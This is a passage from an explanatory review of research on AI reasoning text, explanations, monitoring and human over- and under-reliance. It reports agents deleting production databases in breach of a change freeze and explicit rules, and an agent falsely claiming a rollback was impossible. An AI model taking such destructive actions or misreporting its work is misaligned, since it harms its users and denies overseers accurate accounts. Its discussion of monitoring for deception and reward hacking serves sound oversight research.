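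The example also shows a weakness in the measure, which didn't test whether the final answer changed. Removing C changed the next sentence, but the model might still have reached 540 metres. In a question about a dance class, the decisive sentence was "Let me calculate 25% of 16". The model divided 16 by 4 when that sentence was present and started from 0.25 when it was removed, which is the same calculation in another form.

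In a problem about discounted glasses, the model worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers removed its opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to a conclusion without questioning the total. Most participants had picked a sentence that calculated the discounted price. A reader has no reason to suspect that a filler phrase could determine whether a model questions its result.

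The problems were also very easy. Both models solved all of them and may not have needed much of the reasoning they wrote. When a fact appears in several places, removing one mention changes nothing, so the test can classify an essential fact as irrelevant. A model that loses its latest sentence also tends to write it again, so the options never included the sentence immediately before the target, even though it is often the most natural choice.

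The 29 per cent result counts against reading the text to find out why the model did what it did and then predicting how it will handle the next case. It doesn't mean that people can't follow the arithmetic, since an overseer can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentence led to which. Levy and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so their experiment can't show whether the misreading lets errors through.

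### The argument over showing reasons to users

Lack and colleagues argued in November 2026 that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. In their account, a line like "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" makes the system look like something that thinks. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, since humans also think and most of them aren't qualified to advise on a drug dose. Users are likely to defer when they also believe that the system knows better, a belief encouraged by machines' long-standing reputation for precision. The stated reasons can then replace the user's own weighing of the evidence.

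The paper also warns that users may generalise too far. A doctor who has seen a model detect pneumonia on chest scans might trust it with rarer conditions that it handles badly, especially if its explanations suggest a general understanding of medicine.

Lack and colleagues argue that more faithful explanations wouldn't be enough to show that a model's answers are right, because a model can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong one. They compare AI tools to drugs, some of which doctors prescribe without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that they are effective. On this view, a hospital should judge an AI tool by clinical studies of its results, and the explanations that come with its answers can't replace those studies.

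The paper makes a conceptual argument, reports no experiment of its own, and describes the evidence from everyday use as largely anecdotal. It also cites research in which experienced doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did, so the danger probably depends on the reader. Experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning text makes people accept more wrong answers.

Stated reasons can also be useful even if they don't record how the model reached its answer. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dose for a patient who "weighs 80 kg", but the chart lists 60 kg. A pharmacist can catch the error whether or not the model used the weight to choose the dose. Without the stated reason, the pharmacist would have to find the problem unaided. The case against showing reasons is therefore stronger when readers can't check them, as when a patient reads about a rare disease.

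Lack and colleagues accept that reasoning text can improve accuracy and help with moderation. Other researchers value it for monitoring, in which a person or another model checks the text for problems. According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, monitors look for deception, reliance on particular information in the input, and reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded.

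Monitoring can work only if the reasoning text carries information, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's reasoning text, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave it to other models. On 100 medical calculations, different models reached the same answer 25 per cent of the time with no reasoning text and up to 66 per cent of the time when they shared the same text. OpenThinker-7B got 18 per cent of the problems right with no reasoning text and 44 per cent with text from the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Text from a much smaller model lowered GPT-OSS-20B's own score from 45 to 24 per cent.

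This shows that the text can steer an answer, including towards a wrong one, but not that it is a full account of what the first model computed. A monitor can still use an incomplete account. A mention of leaked grading code, for example, is worth investigating even if many other reasoning texts leave such things out. Young's results suggest that a monitor who read only the answers would miss most of what the reasoning text reveals.

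The 2026 tests of monitoring have this more modest aim. In the tests used in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a separate model reads the reasoning text without the final answer. Depending on the test, its task is to detect an outside influence on the response, find the steps needed to solve a problem, or predict some property of the answer.

Monitoring may work better on tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. If a calculation is too long for the model to complete in a single run, it has to write intermediate results in the text, where a monitor can read them. Anthropic acknowledges that its hint questions weren't hard enough to require this. Its models were less faithful on the more difficult questions, but this is weak evidence against the idea because a model can use a planted answer without solving the problem. How far the idea holds is still disputed, and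 *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states the contrary finding in its title.

Training models to rely more on their reasoning has helped only a little. When Anthropic trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, faithfulness at first rose by 63 per cent of its starting value on one test and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off at scores of 28 and 20 per cent respectively.

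The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can monitor reasoning text without showing it to users, which would give Lack and colleagues most of what they ask for. The drawback is that overseers outside the company then have to depend on its monitoring.

### Asking a system to account for itself

People ask AI systems to explain themselves most urgently after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from ordinary instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when it saw empty query results. A log could confirm the commands but not the panic, which is an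 explanation a person might well give in the same position.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion with a rollback, a function that returns a project to an earlier saved state, because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", but his own post is the better source. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, also stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

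Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had better understood how readily AI systems "lie", he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it. This is unusually direct testimony that someone relied on a system's account of itself, though it is one man's recollection. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell what led the agent to rule out a rollback.

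How people ask a model about a mistake can also shape its answer. Lemkin had the agent rate the severity of its actions out of 100 and, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. At the least, a model asked for an apology will probably produce one whether or not it has identified the cause of the mistake.

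A system can also give contradictory accounts of the same event. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of its built-in chatbot, Grok. One of Grok's replies attributed the suspension to its statements about Gaza. Another, which Gizmodo also quotes, denied that the suspension had happened. A user who saw only one of these replies would not have known about the other. ChatGPT's account of its own output was similarly unreliable in *Mata v. Avianca*, where it said that cases it had invented were real.

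In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent to explain itself and published what he called a "written confession" (Cape Argus (2026) reprints part of it). "I guessed instead of verifying," the agent wrote, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, later retold the incident and presented the agent's statement as the explanation. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical that anyone could expect the chatbot to apportion fault accurately.

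Parts of the agent's statement are easy to verify. Its instructions contained the rules, and the deletion happened. Its claim that it "guessed" is about what happened inside the model, and nobody has published evidence for or against it. Crane's account, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, includes causes outside the model. The agent had found a digital key in an unrelated file. Crane says the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the deletion without asking for confirmation and stored the backups where the same command would erase them. Railway later restored the data.

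Someone who accepted the agent's confession as the explanation for what it did would probably respond by writing stricter rules for it, but PocketOS already had explicit rules. A key without permission to delete anything would have protected the database whatever the agent's reason for trying to delete it.

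## How visible reasoning and explanations change what people accept

Misreading a model's reasoning matters for oversight only if it changes what the reader accepts, which Levy and colleagues didn't test. In other experiments, people had to accept or reject answers, and the results were more mixed than some of the researchers' own summaries suggest.

### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 25 people in each of five groups. Each participant judged a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose high school graduates who could follow an argument about such problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Participants earned $3, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

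DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's raw reasoning text, and a third saw a short summary of that text. A fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
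|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". The table fits this for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. It doesn't fit for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but left over-reliance unchanged at 54 per cent. They also write that both displays significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results false trust was lower with both.

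The sample is too small to establish that the reasoning text did what a good explanation should do, although it appeared to raise acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 28 points for the rise in right answers accepted. For wrong answers, the interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each participant's eight judgements as independent. Reasoning text could therefore cause or prevent a good deal of over-reliance, and an experiment of this size could easily miss either effect.

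The paper's significance tests don't settle the main claim, which requires comparing reasoning text with the answer alone. They all compare other groups with the group that saw both sides. Twelve tests covered correct judgements, right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted, and two of them reached the usual 5 per cent threshold. People who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements than people who saw both sides, and people who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 such results in 12 tests, and a simpler comparison of the one-sided and two-sided groups gave an interval that included zero.

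Palod and colleagues favour the two-sided display and describe it as the only one that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet participants who saw reasoning text made just as many correct judgements. Showing both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points, but it lowered acceptance of right answers by the same amount. These effects cancelled out because half of the answers in the study were wrong. If a system were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved in the same way, showing both sides instead of reasoning text would stop people from accepting 0.7 wrong answers and 6.6 right ones per 100 answers. It would be worth doing only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as failing to accept a right one.

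The paper's worked example suggests why showing both sides mostly made people more cautious. The model's answer to a calculus problem is right, and the case against it lists slips someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a term, without identifying any flaw in the solution. A model can write such a list about any answer, so it gives readers a reason to doubt but little help in judging whether the doubt is justified.

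### Readers who could solve the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in each case.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning text | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
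| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without an explanation, presumably because they could compare the model's answer with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the model's answer. They did better with any kind of explanation, which makes sense because they had nothing else to judge the answer by.

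There are too few judgements to rank the displays more finely. Each group made at most 200, and splitting these by familiarity leaves some subgroups with few. Palod and colleagues recommend showing both sides even to lay users, but people who couldn't solve the problem made slightly more correct judgements and showed slightly less false trust when they saw reasoning text instead.

### Confidence and the length of an explanation

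Raw reasoning text is usually long, and length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave 301 US adults questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which the product doesn't normally display. They first measured discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that the explanations didn't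 convey.

People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50 per cent. Someone with an accurate idea of how these models usually performed could have expected too much of them on these questions.

A second experiment compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statement, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

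This is good evidence that longer explanations can persuade people without informing them, because the same participants saw explanations of every length and the researchers balanced the lengths across questions. The models are old, but the result is about how people read. It may not extend to reasoning text that runs to thousands of words. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the raw reasoning text was by far the longest display, but participants accepted the largest share of wrong answers when they saw an argument of at most 250 words.

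Greater confidence also doesn't translate directly into acceptance. On the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues had participants choose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82 per cent of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Choosing differently made them slightly less accurate because most of them didn't know the subject well enough to find a better answer.

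People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own choices didn't become more accurate.

### Which errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether mistakes in an explanation warn readers by planting errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 US crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. Half of the verdicts disagreed with human annotators' label for the situation.

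| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but only 39 per cent of omissions. Even that figure overstates how well they detected omissions, since 15.5 per cent of readers reported an error when there was none. An omission is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has to work out what the text should have contained. Some omitted steps may also have seemed too obvious to need stating. Readers who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21).

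Omissions are also common in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine the reasoning of six models, and it found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the texts. Using another model to check for omissions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model prompted specifically to find them caught 90 per cent but also wrongly flagged half of the sound texts.

Readers' reactions depended even more on the verdict than on the reasoning. When sound reasoning led to a verdict that matched the annotators' label, 4 per cent of readers reported an error and average agreement was 5.86. When it led to a verdict that contradicted the label, 27 per cent reported an error and agreement was 2.54. The worst planted error lowered average agreement by 0.8 points, while a verdict that contradicted the label lowered it by 3.3. Readers seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed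 with the verdict. That is sometimes reasonable, since an argument for a wrong conclusion probably has a flaw. But it makes reasoning text a weak safeguard against a wrong answer that the overseer already finds plausible.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words like "perhaps" to some texts and "definitely" to others. Readers reported errors in 50.4 per cent of hedged texts, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. These averages evidently include sound texts, because the overall figure for flawed texts alone was about 58 per cent. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues report that confident wording had its largest effect on omissions. Although readers reported fewer errors in confident texts, tone made no detectable difference to trust or to agreement with the verdict, so this experiment does not show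 that confident reasoning increases acceptance.

Readers can do much better when the text is short and their job is to find the mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, with an error planted in some of the texts. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of sound texts. With the format they liked best, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they found 57.1 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of sound texts.

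Each of these rates comes from fewer than 50 judgements, and the texts averaged under four steps. Lim and colleagues also measured whether people could find errors, not whether they accepted answers. Still, the result shows that people can check a model's reasoning if it is brief and within their competence, though what they prefer to read doesn't reliably match what helps them.

### Doctors reading a model's diagnosis

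Specialists are better placed than crowd workers to spot a bad argument. Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were sceptical of diagnoses that came without a transparent justification. This finding describes their attitude and doesn't show whether a justification would help them reject wrong diagnoses.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone.

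Part of that gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got 80 per cent of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy among radiologists in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the correctness of GPT-4's advice was the same in every format, radiologists were 94.0 per cent accurate with the reasoning and 89.6 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

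The figures on wrong advice don't support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed 30.4 per cent of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. Without it, they followed 30.6 per cent when the few words accompanying the diagnosis were also wrong, and 25.0 per cent when those words were right. The reasoning evidently didn't lead them into many more errors, but it didn't help them reject wrong diagnoses either.

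The list of five diagnoses was more worrying, because radiologists gave its first entry as their diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time when that entry was wrong. Unlike the two-sided arguments, the list did not seem to encourage doubt. However, GPT-4's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only seven cases in the list format, five with the diagnosis alone and four with step-by-step reasoning. These weren't all the same cases, so some of the difference between formats may come from how tempting the particular wrong diagnoses were.

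Other medical studies also provide little evidence that explanations protect against accepting wrong answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased reply from the model. Revealing the model's reasoning didn't measurably reduce this effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which an LLM's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

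People can also follow wrong advice that comes with no persuasive text. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested categories they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up the system's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Fluent text could plausibly make this worse, but according to the review, none of the studies it identified tested that directly.

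### What readers take the text to be

In all these experiments, people are shown an explanation and asked to judge something. At work, many people may barely read the explanation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people as they used a GPT-4 chatbot with planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole passages. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway.

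The experiments also provide little evidence about why displayed reasoning affects acceptance. Readers may take it for a record of the model's work, or there may be some other reason.

Palod and colleagues came closest to measuring that belief. After each judgement, they asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People who saw the one-sided argument answered yes 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for those who saw the actual reasoning text. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after R1 had answered, so it couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. Many participants evidently mistook an argument supporting the answer for an explanation of how the model reached it.

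When participants found the reasoning text helpful in this sense, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, compared with 35.6 per cent when they didn't. Their judgements were also less often correct when they found it helpful (55.8 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent). But they were asked about the reasoning after they had made their decision, and someone who has just decided that an answer is right is naturally inclined to find the reasoning helpful. The same difficulty affects *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which asked physicians whether a chatbot's citations supported its answers. Physicians who thought so were more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, but the researchers didn't assign that belief at random.

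Researchers could test this better by showing everyone the same text, but telling one group that the model wrote it while working out the answer and a second group that another model wrote it afterwards to defend the answer. If the second group accepted fewer wrong answers, the belief that the text is a record of the model's reasoning would be causing some of the over-reliance. If both groups accepted the same number, correcting that belief would probably do little to stop people accepting wrong answers.

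## Beliefs that make overseers reject good answers or misjudge where a model will fail

Overseers who reject a correct answer usually don't find out that it was correct, because nobody goes back to check rejected answers. Experience therefore does little to correct the beliefs behind under-reliance, whereas an overseer who accepts a wrong answer may discover the mistake when a client complains or a court looks for the citation.

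### Slogans that justify a rejection

A language model does predict the next token, as the phrase "just autocomplete" implies, but predicting it well can take a lot of work. When Claude added 36 and 59, it had to work out the sum to predict the answer. The phrase misleads people who treat a model's training method as a limit on what it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A referee who rejects all AI-assisted mathematics on principle would have to reject that work too.

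A model predicts text given a particular prompt, so asking a tax question in a lawyer's terms makes a lawyer's answer more probable. Calling a model "the average of the internet" wrongly implies that its answer would fall somewhere between a tax lawyer's and an uninformed layperson's. Lin attributes bland output mostly to product choices, such as settings that favour the most probable tokens and training that rewards generic phrasing. Systems that generate many candidate answers and keep the best can do much better than the average. Lin's examples include AlphaEvolve, which uses an LLM to guide a search for mathematical solutions. On 67 problems, it matched the best-known solution in most cases and improved on several. This approach works best when software can score the candidates, which it can't easily do for essays.

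The slogan has some truth in ordinary use. Lin cites a study in which stories written with an LLM's help were more creative individually but more alike as a group. An editor may well be tired of reading similar submissions, but their similarity isn't evidence that the next one is wrong.

The belief that a chatbot knows nothing after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends, is true of the model's weights but not of a product that has just searched the web. Someone who relies on it may reject a correct figure for this year's tax allowance, even though the log of tool calls shows that the chatbot opened the tax authority's page. That suspicion would be sensible if the chatbot had no search. People who learned the rule in 2023 had good reason to believe it, and the chat window may not show that it no longer holds.

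Lin doesn't measure how often such beliefs lead people to reject sound work. The closest experimental evidence comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues. People who watched the machine video they tested rejected more of the self-contradictory replies, although half of those replies were correct.

### Do publishers' policies make these mistakes?

Lin's institutional examples are the AI policies of SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA). The quoted wording supports some of the accusations much better than others.

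| Policy wording | Misconception Lin finds | Does the wording commit it? |
|---|---|---|
| APS: LLMs can produce text that is plausible as language but not as science | Just autocomplete | No. "Can" allows for text that is both |
| SAGE: the training data of some LLMs may stop at a particular year, which can leave gaps or errors | Average of the internet | No. It is hedged, and it concerns dates |
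| APS: some LLMs have a training cutoff and "therefore present an incomplete picture" | Average of the internet | Partly. The "therefore" overlooks web search |
| SAGE and APS: an LLM may reproduce substantial text from other sources | Just memorises its training data | No. Lin agrees that this happens |
| APA: whoever runs the AI "will likely have access" to what people enter | Remembers everything, or nothing | No. It concerns who can see the data |
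| SAGE and APS: LLMs are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | Thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Yes |

Several of Lin's objections are about emphasis. Lin argues that a warning about copied passages draws attention away from uncredited paraphrase, which is more common. That may be a good reason to revise the policy, but an editor can worry about copying without believing that models only copy. Lin also objects that the APA's warning lumps together products that store and reuse data in different ways. This is a fair point about detail, but the warning is still sound advice for someone about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot. The two passages on cutoffs don't fit the misconception Lin assigns them to, since a model can have old information without averaging anything.

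The statement about creative and critical thinking, by contrast, has no hedge and doesn't specify a task, so nobody could test it. An editor who believed it would have a reason to mark down an AI-assisted analysis before reading it. Lin suggests asking instead which task is involved and how reliably a particular system does it.

Even so, the rules don't depend on that sentence. They emphasise disclosing AI use, verifying citations and protecting confidential material, all of which Lin supports. Lin also cites an analysis in which about 70 per cent of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept rising, and its rate didn't differ detectably between journals with and without a policy. The policies evidently haven't deterred many authors from using LLMs, but Lin's evidence doesn't show whether they lead editors to reject good papers.

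### Where people expect a model to fail

An overseer who neither trusts nor dismisses everything still has to decide what to check, which requires some idea of the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it doesn't. Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 100 claims. The model misreads the policy terms in 2 of them and miscounts the damaged items in the photographs in 15. An assessor who assumes that counting is easy for the model and interpreting policy terms is hard will check every reading of the terms and none of the counts. This assessor will catch 2 of the 17 errors, whereas checking only the counts would have caught 15.

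The assessor's assumption would be reasonable for a human colleague. People learn arithmetic before calculus, so someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. A model's skills needn't come in the same order, but people have far more practice judging one another than judging models.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people use an LLM's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change participants' estimates, so the researchers increasingly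 selected pairs that seemed likely to change them.

People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46 and 32 per cent in a model that the researchers trained on the responses. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change it. People would judge a human chemist this way, but judging an LLM this way could lead an overseer to reject good chemistry answers because of an unrelated mistake.

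The researchers also show how a better model can do worse in use. They define its performance in use as

*Σ h(x) × t(x)*

where *h(x)* is the share of the user's questions made up by question *x*, and *t(x)* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes *h* in advance. In real use, *h* depends on what people believe the model can do.

In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model may correctly limit it to arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second solve a hard problem may hand it all three subjects. If the questions divide equally among them, it gets a third wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can. (The user also gets correct answers in multivariable calculus, which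 the first model couldn't provide, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.)

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They scored eight models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50 per cent likely to be right. It also had the best score at a threshold of 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, but the best was only 0.392. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong, so the best and worst models differed by only about one percentage point of doubt.

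The individual failures are more convincing. Meta's Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also followed a series of position swaps in a football team but failed on an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had raised their expectations for the question the model got wrong.

### Easy questions in 2026

Llama-2 is now several generations old, and anyone who still expects chatbots to fail at sums will often check the wrong thing. But the best models still don't fail in the same places as people. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a test of 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

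*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports how 18 models did on questions that come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4 per cent. Much of the drop may be simple compounding, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. An overseer therefore can't conclude from one correct answer, or even several, that the next will be correct.

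These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday easy questions. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd for such a capable system. The exam is therefore useful for finding errors that people wouldn't think to check for, but it doesn't reliably show how common those errors are. It also didn't measure what users expect of the models.

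Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. Other tests found larger gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models reached 65.6 per cent even with three tries at each. An overseer with time for only a few checks should therefore probably use some of them on what the model reports seeing in pictures, even ones that look simple.

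Experience with one model is also a poor guide to another. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly succeeded on different problems. The consistency scores of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent in Kelly and colleagues' test. Someone whose impression of AI comes from a small, fast model may reject answers from a better one, even if both came out in the same year.

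Kelly and colleagues began their search for questions with widely shared social media posts about simple AI errors. Many people probably learn from such posts where AI fails. If wrong answers count for more than right ones, as Vafa and colleagues found, a picture of a chatbot miscounting mugs could make people doubt its legal or medical answers too. The posts also stay online after the model has changed.

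### Doctors with access to a better diagnostician

Rejecting good answers does the most harm when the system is better at the task than its overseer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied such a situation in late 2023 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the first of the two diagnostic trials that Lin cites. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

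The 2-point gain from access to GPT-4 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it, but that lead is also uncertain (the interval runs from 2 to 30 points) because GPT-4 was run on the six cases only three times. The scores measure the quality of written reasoning, not the share of patients the doctors diagnosed correctly.

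One explanation is mistrust. Adam Rodman, an investigator in the trial, told The New York Times that doctors "didn’t listen to AI" when it disagreed with them, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024). The published trial doesn't report how often this happened. All 22 doctors whose chat transcripts survived used GPT-4, but they may still have ignored its advice.

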